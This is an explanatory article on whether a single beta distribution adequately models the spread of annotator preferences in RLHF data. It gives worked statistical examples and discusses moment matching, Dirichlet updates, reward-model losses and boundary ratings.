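# Is a single beta distribution too restrictive for the preferences of annotator populations?

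## Annotators, preference distributions and the beta distribution

An annotator is a person who judges items for a dataset, such as pairs of sentences, images or answers from an AI system. Annotators who judge the same item often disagree, and the spread of their judgements over the scale is a preference distribution. The beta distribution is a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, each determined by two positive numbers, alpha and beta. Some researchers use one such curve to describe the judgements of a whole population of annotators. The objection is that two numbers are too few, because people can disagree in patterns that no beta curve fits.

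### What annotators do

Many annotators are crowdsourced workers, who take small paid tasks online. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as typical. But professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Their tasks come in two main forms, one of which is the graded rating. For the *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset, about 200 people in the United States scored AI responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, after a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), defines the helpfulness scores. A 4 means the response is extremely helpful and fully in the spirit of the request, a 2 means it helps in part but misses the overall goal, and a 0 means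 it is no use at all.

The other form is a choice between two answers to the same prompt. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer one answer, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Before training, developers usually reduce these ratings to a binary signal, with one answer chosen and the other rejected. Lambert notes that this happens even with the eight-point ratings.

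These choices train a reward model, the program that scores an AI system's answers during training because people cannot score them all. Developers typically take a language model and add a final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Training then raises the score of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the AI system to produce answers with higher scores. This process preserves very little of the annotators' disagreement. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and the reward model retains nothing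 else about those annotators. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), points out that this approach implicitly assumes all annotators share a single preference mechanism.

### Why several people judge the same item

Researchers have traditionally asked several annotators to label the same item in order to catch errors, which happen when people lose concentration, misread guidelines or click the wrong button. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement caused by such errors as noise, and distinguishes it from disagreement that arises because a task calls on people's own beliefs and experience. More careful instructions will not remove the second kind, and on the paper's view researchers should record and analyse it.

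*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of HelpSteer2 and of MultiPref, a dataset in which several people compare the same two responses. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet the major public preference datasets have either one annotator per example or one consensus label, so nobody can recover the distribution of annotators' preferences from them.

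Whether to estimate the distribution of preferences depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure just described. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgements to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. If they stand in for the designers, disagreement is mostly statistical noise and a majority label is often enough. A majority label is also often enough for objective facts, because combining many fallible judgements can correct individual mistakes. But if the annotators provide evidence about what a community finds offensive, the spread of opinion is what needs estimating, and Coyne favours reporting the percentage of "yes" answers over a single verdict. For annotators with authority, he thinks the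 choice needs a further moral argument, with majority rule as one starting point.

People answer questions on which they have no opinion and make up preferences on the spot, which complicates the interpretation of any fitted curve, beta or not. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A "preference distribution" is therefore strictly a distribution of answers, and some of its width probably doesn't come from preferences.

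### What averaging discards

Suppose four panels of eight annotators each rate a different response from 0 to 4.

| Panel | Ratings | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 4 |

If a developer stores only the mean, the four panels have identical records. Panel A agrees that the response is middling, while half of panel D finds it excellent and the other half finds it useless. The dataset records a 2 for panel D, although nobody on the panel gave that rating.

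The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, partly solves this problem. A and D have different variances, and neither matches that of B or C. B and C have the same variance, even though B consists of two camps and C of a consensus with one dissenter on each side. Any method that starts from only the mean and variance must therefore treat B and C alike.

Suppose ten annotators rate an answer from 0 to 10 and give it 4, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9. Dividing by ten puts the ratings on the interval from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.03. The mode, the most common value, is 0.8; for a smooth curve, a mode is a peak. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Here it is about −0.69, negative because the longer tail runs towards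 the low ratings.

A moment is the average of a power of a quantity. The first moment of these ratings is their average, 0.7, and the second is the average of their squares, 0.52. Subtracting the square of the first from the second gives the variance, 0.52 − 0.49 = 0.03. Knowing the first two moments is therefore equivalent to knowing the mean and variance, while calculating skewness also requires the third.

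### The beta density and moment matching

A density is a curve whose area over any stretch of the scale gives the share of the population in that stretch. For the beta distribution it is

$$f(x) \propto x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}, \qquad 0<x<1,$$

where the omitted constant makes the total area 1. Raising alpha shifts weight towards 1, and raising beta shifts it towards 0. The mean and variance are

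$$\mu=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \sigma^2=\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

Moment matching means choosing alpha and beta so that these two values equal the mean and variance of the data. The last expression makes this quick, because it gives the sum of the parameters directly:

$$\alpha+\beta=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma^2}-1.$$

For the ten ratings, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and 0.21/0.03 = 7, so alpha and beta add up to 7 − 1 = 6. Since the mean is 0.7, alpha = 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and beta = 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The resulting density is proportional to $x^{3.2}(1-x)^{0.8}$. It has a single peak at $(\alpha-1)/(\alpha+\beta-2)$ = 3.2/4 = 0.8, which is also the most common rating.

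Matching the mean and variance fully determines the beta distribution, so its skewness cannot be fitted separately. This beta has a skewness of about −0.58, while the ten ratings have a skewness of −0.69. That is close enough for most purposes, but the method does not guarantee a close match for other ratings.

Moment matching gives a valid beta distribution whenever the variance is above zero and below $\mu(1-\mu)$, the largest variance possible on [0, 1] at that mean. After dividing by four, this rules out panel A, which has no variance, and panel D, which has the maximum, 0.25, because everyone sits at an end of the scale. Panels B and C both give alpha = beta = 1.5. Panel B is the simplest two-group population, with half the annotators at 0.25 and half at 0.75, but the fitted curve is one broad hump centred on 0.5, and nothing in the calculation indicates the mismatch.

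### Why people choose a beta

The most obvious advantage of a beta distribution is that it puts no annotators outside the rating scale. A normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0.7 and variance 0.03 would put about 4% of them above 1, the highest rating they could give.

The parameters are also easy to interpret. Their ratio sets the mean, and their sum sets how tightly judgements cluster around it. Multiplying both parameters in the worked example by ten, to 42 and 18, keeps the mean at 0.7 but reduces the variance from 0.03 to about 0.0034.

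A beta distribution is also easy to update with new data, which statisticians have long valued. Suppose it expresses someone's belief about an unknown probability $x$ of answering yes, rather than a spread of ratings (the formula is the same for both). The likelihood of $k$ yes answers and $m$ no answers is proportional to $x^k(1-x)^m$. Multiplying this by the beta density just adds to the exponents, so the updated belief is also a beta, with parameters $\alpha+k$ and $\beta+m$. For example, if the parameters start at 4.2 and 1.8, five yes and five no answers change them to 9.2 and 6.8, and the mean drops from 0.7 to 0.575. In *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) modeled population preference with a beta partly because it can be updated as preferences change, though the annotators in their experiments were personas simulated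 by a commercial language model.

The beta family is also surprisingly varied for one with only two parameters. Its density is flat when alpha = beta = 1 and a narrow symmetric hump when both are 20. It has a lopsided peak when alpha = 4.2 and beta = 1.8, and it is a U that rises towards both ends of the scale when both are 0.5.

*Beyond the Mean* (Pinitas and Maglogiannis, 2026) uses most of these properties to model emotion ratings. Its program predicts only a mean and a standard deviation, and the beta formulas then give the median, quartiles and skewness without separate training. This worked reasonably well for the median and quartiles, but the formulas can give an inaccurate skewness. On RECOLA, one of the paper's two datasets, agreement between predicted and target skewness was between 0.01 and 0.03 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Programs trained directly on skewness did no better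 there, so the poor result may be due more to the difficulty of the task than to the beta.

### The charge that a beta is too restrictive

Pinitas and Maglogiannis concede that a beta distribution can only have one peak or a U shape, and that ratings may have several peaks when groups of annotators interpret the same behaviour differently. This alone does not show that a single beta is too restrictive, a conclusion that requires four premises.

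1. **A beta cannot take certain shapes, whatever the values of alpha and beta.** This is a matter of mathematics, and the density settles it.

2. **Real annotator populations have those shapes.** Disagreement alone does not establish this, since a wide hump is disagreement too. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated ratings of AI responses often form clusters or polarise. Polarisation towards the two ends of the scale is something that a beta can represent; two clusters in the interior are not.

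3. **The data can reveal them.** Most items have only a handful of judgements, and a handful drawn from one broad hump can easily look like two camps. If no feasible dataset could tell the two apart, a more flexible curve would mostly be fitting accidents.

4. **The difference changes a decision.** Someone who needs only the mean loses nothing by using a beta with the right mean and the wrong shape. Li and colleagues, for example, predict the share of annotators behind each of six labels, then collapse those shares into a weighted sum before they train the language model, and any two distributions with the same weighted sum earn a response the same reward.

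## Three quantities a beta distribution is used to describe

Researchers use beta distributions to describe three quantities that range from 0 to 1: an unknown share of a population, the ratings that annotators give one item, and each annotator's hidden probability of answering yes. These uses are easy to confuse because the formula is the same. The objection that a single beta is too restrictive applies to the ratings and the yes-probabilities, but not to uncertainty about a share.

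### Uncertainty about one share

Suppose ten annotators compare answers A and B, and seven prefer A. The share of the whole population that prefers A is a single unknown number. A researcher who initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible has a uniform prior, Beta(1,1). Adding the seven votes for A to the first parameter and the three for B to the second gives Beta(8,4). Its mean is 8/12, about 0.67, and 95% of its area lies between 0.39 and 0.89. If 700 of 1,000 annotators prefer A, the result is Beta(701,301), with 95% of its area between 0.67 and 0.73.

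The annotators disagree just as much in the large sample as in the small one, since three in ten prefer B in both. But the researcher knows the share far more precisely in the large sample, and the standard deviation of the curve falls from 0.13 to 0.014. A narrow curve of this kind therefore doesn't show consensus. If 500 of 1,000 annotators prefer A, the population is about as divided as it can be, yet Beta(501,501) has a standard deviation of only 0.016.

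If the annotators are drawn at random from the population and the prior is flat, the beta follows from the rules of probability, so nobody has to choose it for its shape. People can still disagree about the prior. Someone who expects A to win might start from Beta(2,1), and someone who expects B to win from Beta(1,2). After seven of ten votes go to A, their posterior means are 0.69 and 0.62. After 700 of 1,000, they are 0.700 and 0.699. A more unusual prior, such as one with two peaks, would matter more in a small sample, but enough votes will overwhelm any smooth prior that doesn't exclude the true share. A sample that misrepresents the population is a much bigger problem, and a more flexible distribution wouldn't fix it.

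### The spread of graded ratings

With graded ratings, each annotator has a position on the scale, and the height of the curve shows how densely annotators cluster around each position. Pinitas and Maglogiannis use a beta this way for emotion ratings. The width of the curve now measures disagreement, so adding annotators doesn't shrink it. If panel B grows from eight people to 8,000, with half still at 0.25 and half at 0.75, the variance stays at 0.0625 and moment matching still gives alpha = beta = 1.5. Only the standard error of the average rating shrinks, from about 0.09 to 0.003.

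The researcher assumes that ratings follow a beta distribution. No theorem guarantees this, and for panel B the assumption is badly wrong. Dividing the fitted curve into five equal intervals, one for each rating from 0 to 4, puts about 14% of annotators at 0, 23% at 1, 25% at 2, 23% at 3 and 14% at 4. Half the panel actually chose 1 and half chose 3, so nobody gave the rating of 2 that the curve predicts to be most common. With 8,000 annotators, the curve would be just as wrong, but the researcher would have much stronger evidence of the error.

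### The spread of yes-probabilities

Many tasks ask for a yes or a no, such as whether a comment is offensive. One annotator might say yes to a quarter of borderline comments, and another to three-quarters. Items can differ too, as when 10% of the population finds one comment offensive and 60% finds another offensive. A curve can show how the probability of a yes varies across annotators or across items. Statisticians call this curve a mixing distribution because the answers come from a mix of people or items with different probabilities. When the curve is a beta distribution, the model for the number of yes answers is called the beta-binomial.

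The spread across items can also serve as a prior for the next item. Suppose a moderation team knows from past work that 25% of people say yes to half of its comments, and 75% say yes to the other half. Three people judge a new comment, and all say yes. Each yes is three times as likely for a 75% comment as for a 25% one, so the odds are 27 to 1 that this is a 75% comment. The chance that a fourth person says yes is 0.73.

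If the team had summarised its past comments with the beta that has the same mean and variance, Beta(1.5,1.5), three yes answers would turn it into Beta(4.5,1.5). The chance of a fourth yes would be 0.75, which is hardly different. But Beta(4.5,1.5) also implies a probability of about 20% that more than nine in ten people would say yes, and the team's records contain no such comment. Assuming a beta therefore harms the average prediction here much less than the prediction of near-consensus. So a single beta is too restrictive for yes-probabilities, though how much this matters depends on what the team wants to predict.

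### What one answer per annotator reveals

Nobody observes a yes-probability directly, and some datasets contain almost no information about how such probabilities vary. Take one item, and let $f(x)$ be the density of yes-probabilities over the population of annotators. If a researcher picks an annotator at random and asks once, the chance of a yes is

$$P(\text{yes})=\int_0^1 x\,f(x)\,dx=\mu.$$

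If $n$ randomly chosen annotators each give one answer, the number of yes answers follows a binomial distribution with parameters $n$ and $\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of $f$. No other feature of $f$ affects this distribution.

For example, everyone in one population might say yes with probability 0.5. In a second, half the people might say yes with probability 0.25 and half with probability 0.75. In a third, half might always say yes and half never. All three have a mean of 0.5, so if ten randomly chosen annotators each answer once, the number of yes answers has the same distribution in all three. The chance of exactly five, for instance, is 24.6%. Single answers from a million annotators would give the mean almost exactly but could not distinguish the populations, which requires repeated answers from the same annotators.

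Data like these cannot show whether a beta is right or wrong. A beta with the correct mean fits perfectly, but so does any other distribution with that mean, so a good fit is not evidence for the beta.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) treat the yes/no labels on an item as draws from a Bernoulli distribution, whose only parameter is the probability $p$ of a yes. They set $p$ to the share of the item's annotators who said yes. The variance is then $p(1-p)$, so the share alone determines how much the annotators disagree.

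Moment matching fails if these answers are treated as ratings of 0 and 1, as it did for panel D, because their variance, $p(1-p)$, is the largest possible at that mean. For a single item with one yes/no answer per annotator, the sensible use of a beta is to express uncertainty about $p$.

### A population "as a beta distribution"

Researchers don't always make clear which quantity they mean. In the first version of their paper on the Distributional Preference Reward Model, from February 2024, Li and colleagues say that they model population preference "as a beta distribution". Their data have no scale of opinion, although the phrase, read on its own, sounds like an assumption about how opinions spread along one.

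Each annotator in their scheme gives a response one of six labels, which combine three levels of helpfulness (helpful, neutral, not helpful) with two of harmlessness (harmless, harmful). For each response, the dataset records the share of annotators who chose each label, and the six shares add up to 1. For example, 90% of annotators might choose "helpful, harmless", 10% "neutral, harmless" and none the other four.

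These labels have no natural order from worst to best. A response that is helpful but harmful, such as clear instructions for something dangerous, isn't obviously better or worse than one that is useless but harmless, and the reward scheme gives the two labels equal value. Li and colleagues could have imposed an order on all six labels and fit a beta distribution to the result, but nothing in the paper suggests that they did.

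Their procedure makes more sense if the beta describes uncertainty about shares. They estimate the six shares, collect more labels, and apply what they call a "beta distribution update mechanism" to refine the estimate. For any one label, adding the vote counts to the parameters of a beta would produce such an update. This reading is a guess, because neither the paper nor its appendices give a formula. If it is right, the charge of restrictiveness does not apply to this model, though the paper's wording seems to invite it.

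Version 3, from May 2024, calls the same object a categorical distribution, which is a list of the shares behind each label. It describes the update as Bayesian, and in effect the update is a running average of the old shares and the new labels. Li and colleagues' abstract for a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, also uses the categorical wording and gives no reason for the change. The new name is better, but it makes little practical difference because the reward model outputs six shares in either version.

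### Uncertainty about six shares

A beta describes uncertainty about one share, and with two labels that is enough, because the other share is whatever remains. Six shares need the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to any number of labels. For shares $p_1,\dots,p_6$ that add up to 1, its density is

$$f(p_1,\dots,p_6)\propto p_1^{a_1-1}\,p_2^{a_2-1}\cdots p_6^{a_6-1},$$

with one positive parameter for each label. Updating works as it does for the beta: each annotator who chooses a label adds 1 to that label's parameter. If $A$ is the sum of all six parameters, then the uncertainty about any single share $p_i$ is a beta distribution, Beta($a_i$, $A-a_i$). So version 1 was close to a correct description, provided its authors meant the shares one at a time.

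Separate betas would ignore the constraint that the shares must add up to 1, which means a higher estimate for one label requires lower estimates elsewhere. Six values drawn from six independent betas would usually not add up to 1. Ni and colleagues treat a problem with several labels as several yes/no problems, and split a dataset of emotions in online posts into three such questions. That is reasonable when a post can express more than one emotion, but less so when each annotator must choose exactly one of six labels.

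Suppose 20 annotators label a response. Nine choose "helpful, harmless", nine choose "not helpful, harmful" and two choose "neutral, harmless". Each label's parameter starts at 1 and increases by 1 for every annotator who chooses that label. The parameters become 10 for each of the two large camps, 3 for the neutral label and 1 for each of the three unused labels, for a total of 26. The estimated share of each large camp is 10/26, or 0.38. Each share's marginal distribution is Beta(10,16), with a standard deviation of 0.09, and the correlation between the two shares is −0.63. If 2,000 annotators split in the same proportions, each large camp's estimated share rises to 0.45 and the standard deviation falls to 0.011.

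These betas can each have a single peak and still describe a sharply polarised population, because each peak marks the most plausible size of one camp. The polarisation appears in the list of shares, which are roughly 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, with zero for the other labels. Such a list can hold any pattern of shares, so a six-label output does not need a more flexible curve to represent a split.

The running average in version 3 also fits this picture. If the earlier estimate counts for $A$ votes and $n$ new annotators give their labels, the mean of the updated Dirichlet is

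$$\text{new share}=\frac{A\times\text{old share}+n\times\text{observed share}}{A+n}.$$

Suppose the old estimate is 80% "helpful, harmless" and 20% "neutral, harmless", and counts for ten votes. Six more annotators then split evenly between the two labels. The first share falls to (8 + 3)/16, about 0.69. If the old estimate had counted for 100 votes, the share would have fallen only to 0.78. The weight of the old estimate matters a great deal when there are few new labels.

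The Dirichlet is a safe choice only when it describes uncertainty about one item's shares. If someone uses it as a mixing distribution, to describe how the six shares vary from one response to the next, it becomes an assumption about the world. Any two shares in a Dirichlet are negatively correlated. On real prompts, "helpful, harmful" and "not helpful, harmful" might well rise together whenever the topic is dangerous, and no choice of the six parameters could reproduce that.

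### How the training loss treats a split

A six-label output can represent a polarised split, but training may not teach a model to predict one. Li and colleagues chose a loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) based on optimal transport, which measures how much of the distribution must move between labels and how far. The distance between two labels is the difference between their fixed rewards.

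They wanted to penalise serious mistakes more. Suppose the true shares are 90% "helpful, harmless" and 10% "neutral, harmless". The loss is 0.15 if the model misplaces the 10% under "not helpful, harmless", and 0.35 if it misplaces them under "not helpful, harmful". Cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting label shares, depends only on the probability given to the labels that annotators chose, so it is the same for both errors.

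But "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" have the same reward, so the distance between them is zero. If half the population finds a response helpful but harmful, the model could predict that everyone finds it unhelpful but harmless, and the loss would still be zero. The format can represent that disagreement, but training doesn't penalize the model for getting it wrong. The problem comes from the rewards, so a different family of distributions wouldn't fix it.

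### A population of personas

The paper could not have tested a beta distribution on people in any case, because an AI model simulated its population. Li and colleagues took prompts and paired responses from a public Anthropic dataset, using 8,000 training examples about helpfulness and 4,000 about harmlessness. They then told a commercial language model that it represented a wide range of people's thoughts and asked it to divide 100% among the six labels. The prompt for the response that the original annotators had rejected also included the preferred response's shares and an instruction to expect a worse result, so some of the difference between the two distributions comes from how the researchers prompted the model.

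Next, the language model played a series of characters, each of whom chose one label. They included a stern 60-year-old scientist, a friendly kindergarten teacher, an aggressive politician, an impulsive teenager and an eccentric artist. Whether these characters split into camps depends on which characters were chosen and how the model plays them, so the result can't show the shape of real opinion. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated preferences are biased, and say they used the method because data from real crowds was lacking.

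In the revised paper, people judged responses from five finished systems. They preferred the system trained with the optimal transport loss 29.7% of the time, against 17.0% for the one trained with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. This is decent evidence that the whole method produces responses people like, but weak evidence that the six shares are accurate, since a model could learn to write better responses from shares that match no real population.

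Ni and colleagues asked language models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters what percentage of annotators would give a positive label, then compared the answers with the human percentages. This comparison bears on the opening estimate in Li and colleagues' procedure, but not on the personas. On HelpSteer2 items where at least a third of the annotators were in the minority, the best combination of model and prompt differed from the human share by 18 percentage points on average.

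Always answering 50% would have done better than the models. The true share on those items lies between a third and two-thirds, so that answer would be off by at most 17 percentage points. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models' input didn't indicate that the items had been selected for disagreement. The systems also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. On a random sample of HelpSteer2 items, which avoids the selection problem, the best correlation between predicted and actual variance was still only 0.23.

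Ni and colleagues also trained two small language models on human labels. One missed the share on the divided items by only 9 points, but on the random HelpSteer2 sample its predicted variance had a correlation of 0.003 with the actual variance. A model that put nearly every item close to 50% would produce both results, so the small error is not strong evidence for using human data. The evidence is stronger on hate speech and emotion, where training on human labels gave much higher correlations.

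The human shares are also uncertain. When two of five annotators say yes, Ni and colleagues record a share of 0.4. Under a uniform prior, the posterior for the share in the wider population is Beta(3,4), which has a standard deviation of about 0.17. That is nearly as large as the models' average error on the divided items, so some of the apparent error may come from the small panels.

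## The shapes a beta distribution can and cannot take

A beta density has at most one peak away from the ends of the scale, and its mean and variance determine the rest of its shape. Both facts follow from the formula, so they aren't really in dispute. People who defend the beta usually argue that the shapes it allows are varied enough for annotator preferences.

### At most one interior turning point

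A smooth curve has a peak where it stops rising and starts to fall. The logarithm of the density rises and falls in the same places as the density itself, and its slope is easier to work with:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\ln f(x)=\frac{\alpha-1}{x}-\frac{\beta-1}{1-x}=\frac{(\alpha-1)-(\alpha+\beta-2)\,x}{x(1-x)}.$$

The denominator is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so the sign of the slope depends only on the numerator. The numerator is a straight line in $x$, which runs from $\alpha-1$ at the left end to $1-\beta$ at the right end. A straight line can cross zero only once, unless it is zero throughout, which happens when alpha = beta = 1. The density therefore has at most one interior turning point, at

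$$x_0=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+\beta-2}.$$

Random's *The Beta Distribution*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, differentiates the density directly and arrives at the same linear factor.

If both parameters are above 1, the line goes from positive to negative, so the density rises to a peak at $x_0$ and then falls. If both are below 1, the line goes from negative to positive, so the density falls to a trough at $x_0$ and then rises. In the remaining cases the line doesn't cross zero inside the interval, and the density only rises, only falls or stays flat.

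| Alpha | Beta | Shape of the density |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 | above 1 | One peak, at $x_0$, with zero height at both ends |
| below 1 | below 1 | A U, lowest at $x_0$ and unbounded at both ends |
| 1 | 1 | Flat |
| below 1 | 1 or more | Falls throughout, unbounded at 0 |
| 1 or more | below 1 | Rises throughout, unbounded at 1 |
| 1 | above 1 | Falls throughout, from a finite height at 0 |
| above 1 | 1 | Rises throughout, to a finite height at 1 |

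No values of alpha and beta can produce two interior peaks, because two peaks and the trough between them make three turning points. A peak at one end and another in the interior is also impossible, because the curve would need two turning points, one at the trough and one at the interior peak.

An unbounded density climbs without limit towards the end of the scale, but the area under it stays finite. With alpha = beta = 0.5, about 6% of the population lies below 0.01 and about 20% below 0.1. Textbooks differ on whether to call these spikes modes. Random treats an unbounded density as having no mode, which would leave a U with none, while other writers count two. This is only a difference in naming, and a U is a good description of people who have gathered at the two extremes.

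### What the mean and variance leave open

The mean and variance of a beta determine its skewness, which in terms of the parameters is

$$\text{skewness}=\frac{2(\beta-\alpha)\sqrt{\alpha+\beta+1}}{(\alpha+\beta+2)\sqrt{\alpha\beta}}.$$

Write $m$ for the mean, $s$ for the standard deviation and $\nu$ for the sum $\alpha+\beta$. Then $\alpha=m\nu$ and $\beta=(1-m)\nu$, so $\beta-\alpha=(1-2m)\nu$ and $\sqrt{\alpha\beta}=\nu\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. The moment-matching formula gives $\nu+1=m(1-m)/s^2$. After substituting all of this, most of the terms cancel:

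$$\text{skewness}=\frac{2(1-2m)\,s}{m(1-m)+s^2}.$$

For the ten ratings in the first worked example, this again gives −0.58.

Everything in the formula is positive except possibly $1-2m$, so the sign of the skewness depends only on whether the mean is above or below 0.5. If the mean is above 0.5, the longer tail has to run towards 0, and if it is below 0.5, towards 1. This is often a sensible assumption, since a population that mostly likes something has more room below its mean than above it. But it is wrong for a population with a mean of 0.6 and a long tail of enthusiasts.

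The skewness is also limited in size. At a fixed mean $m$, it moves further from zero as the standard deviation grows, but the variance cannot exceed $m(1-m)$. Every beta distribution with a mean of 0.6 therefore has a skewness between about −0.41 and 0.

The mean and variance also determine whether the curve is a hump or a U. At a mean of 0.5, the matched beta changes from a hump to a U as the variance passes 1/12 (about 0.083), where it is flat. Suppose two equal camps of annotators move apart from 0.5. When the camps are at 0.3 and 0.7, the matched curve is a hump with both parameters at about 2.6. At 0.21 and 0.79, it is almost flat. At 0.2 and 0.8, both parameters are about 0.89 and the curve is a shallow U with spikes at 0 and 1, although no annotators are at either end. The curve's peaks match the camps' positions only in the limit as both camps reach the ends of the scale.

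### Three populations

The table below gives three populations that a beta distribution describes badly, each for a different reason. The last column shows how much of the matched curve lies where the population has no members.

| Population | Mean and variance | Matched beta | Misplaced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.25, half at 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.0625 | Beta(1.5, 1.5), peak at 0.5 | 25% between 0.4 and 0.6 |
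| 40% at 0.1, 20% at 0.5, 40% at 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.128 | Beta(0.48, 0.48), lowest at 0.5 | 30% within 0.05 of the ends |
| 80% at 0.5, 20% at 1 | 0.6 and 0.04 | Beta(3, 2), peak at 0.67 | 31% below 0.5 |

The first is the two-group population in panel B. The matched beta curve places only 22% of its mass in the ranges around the two actual groups, 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.8. It places more in the middle fifth of the scale, where the population is empty. Someone reading the curve would therefore conclude that moderates slightly outnumber the two groups combined.

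Maximum likelihood, the main alternative to moment matching, also puts the peak at 0.5 for the two-group population. It chooses the parameters that make the observed ratings most probable, which here are alpha = beta = 1.95, and the resulting hump is slightly narrower. When a population is symmetric and its fitted curve has a single peak, that peak must be in the middle, whatever the fitting method.

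Members of real camps don't all sit at a single point. If they spread around their camp's centre with a standard deviation of 0.05, the overall variance rises to 0.065 and both matched parameters fall to 1.42, which are small changes. With enough spread, a beta would fit better because the population would no longer have two peaks. Two bell-shaped groups of equal size and spread produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Below that distance their sum has one peak and a beta may describe it well, so finding that annotators belong to different groups doesn't by itself show that a beta is too restrictive.

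In the second population, 40% of people sit near each end of the scale and 20% in the middle. The matched beta is U-shaped, so it correctly shows a polarised population, but its density is lowest at 0.5, where the middle group is. It puts 12% of its probability in the middle fifth of the scale, which contains 20% of the people. The error is modest in size, but it makes a group with its own opinion look like the tails of the two camps. Fitting by maximum likelihood gives a shallower U, with both parameters at 0.78, and the lowest point is still at 0.5.

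The third population is more ordinary, like one in which 80% of annotators rate a response 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 and 20% rate it 4. The true skewness is +1.5, because the enthusiasts form a tail at the top. The matched Beta(3, 2) has a skewness of −0.29, and no beta with a mean of 0.6 can have a positive one. The curve puts 31% of the annotators below the midpoint, although nobody rated the response that low, and only about 5% above 0.9, where the real share is 20%. The response has no critics, and a sizeable minority gave it the top rating, but a developer who looked at the curve would see a mildly popular response with a substantial group of dissatisfied people.

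This example has no opposed camps. Discussions of the beta's limits tend to focus on populations with two peaks. Populations skewed the wrong way for a beta get less attention, perhaps because their histograms look less striking.

### Answers of exactly 0 or 1

The enthusiasts in the last example chose the top of the scale, 1, which causes a separate problem. At 1, a beta density is zero if beta is above 1 and infinite if beta is below 1. Maximum likelihood multiplies the heights of the curve at all the observed ratings, so a single rating of 1 makes the whole product zero in the first case and infinite in the second, and no best fit exists. A rating of 0 causes the same problem, with alpha in place of beta.

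*Inflated Beta Distributions* (2007) therefore calls the beta unsuitable for data that include zeros or ones. *Scale-Location-Truncated Beta Regression* (2025) makes the same point about standard beta regression, in which the mean of the beta depends on other variables. Moment matching still produces an answer for such data because it needs only the mean and variance, but the answer doesn't show that the beta is unsuitable.

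Exact zeros and ones are common in ratings. Anyone who drags a slider to the end produces one, and on a scale from 0 to 4 every rating of 0 or 4 becomes one after dividing by four. The usual fix is to squeeze the data slightly towards the middle before fitting:

$$y'=\frac{y\,(N-1)+0.5}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of observations. With ten annotators, a rating of 1 becomes 0.95. With a thousand it becomes 0.9995.

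*Thinking inside the bounds* (2024), which is about how people value delayed rewards, objects that this squeeze doesn't come from any model, and that the choice of squeeze can matter a lot because the logarithm changes steeply near 0. For ten annotators split 80–20 between 0.5 and 1, as in the third population, squeezing the ratings and fitting by maximum likelihood gives roughly Beta(2.7, 1.7), a hump with a peak at 0.7. For a thousand annotators split in the same proportions, it gives roughly Beta(1.1, 0.5), which rises all the way to an infinite spike at 1. Opinion is identical in the two cases, but the shape changes because the formula moves the top ratings by an amount that depends on the sample size.

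Graded ratings are better treated as intervals than as points. Taverne and Lambert (2014), in *Inflated Discrete Beta Regression Models for Likert and Discrete Rating Scale Outcomes*, cut the beta distribution's range into equal slices, one for each level of the scale, and use the area under the curve in each slice as the probability of that rating. On a scale from 0 to 4, the probability of a 4 is the area between 0.8 and 1, which is always finite and never zero, so the difficulty with the ends disappears. The limit on shape remains, because equal slices of a curve with one peak give probabilities that rise and then fall, and equal slices of a U give probabilities that fall and then rise. A single beta distribution therefore still cannot produce Panel B's ratings, half of which are 1 and half 3.

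Another remedy adds a separate lump of probability at 0, at 1 or at both. It suits cases where people who rate at an end of the scale differ in kind from people who rate near it, such as someone who refuses on principle to rate any violent image above 0. But Thinking inside the bounds warns that such a model needs a fairly large number of observations, both at the ends and between them, and a panel of five or ten annotators is too small to provide them. The ratings between the ends still follow a single beta, so the model still can't represent two separate moderate camps.

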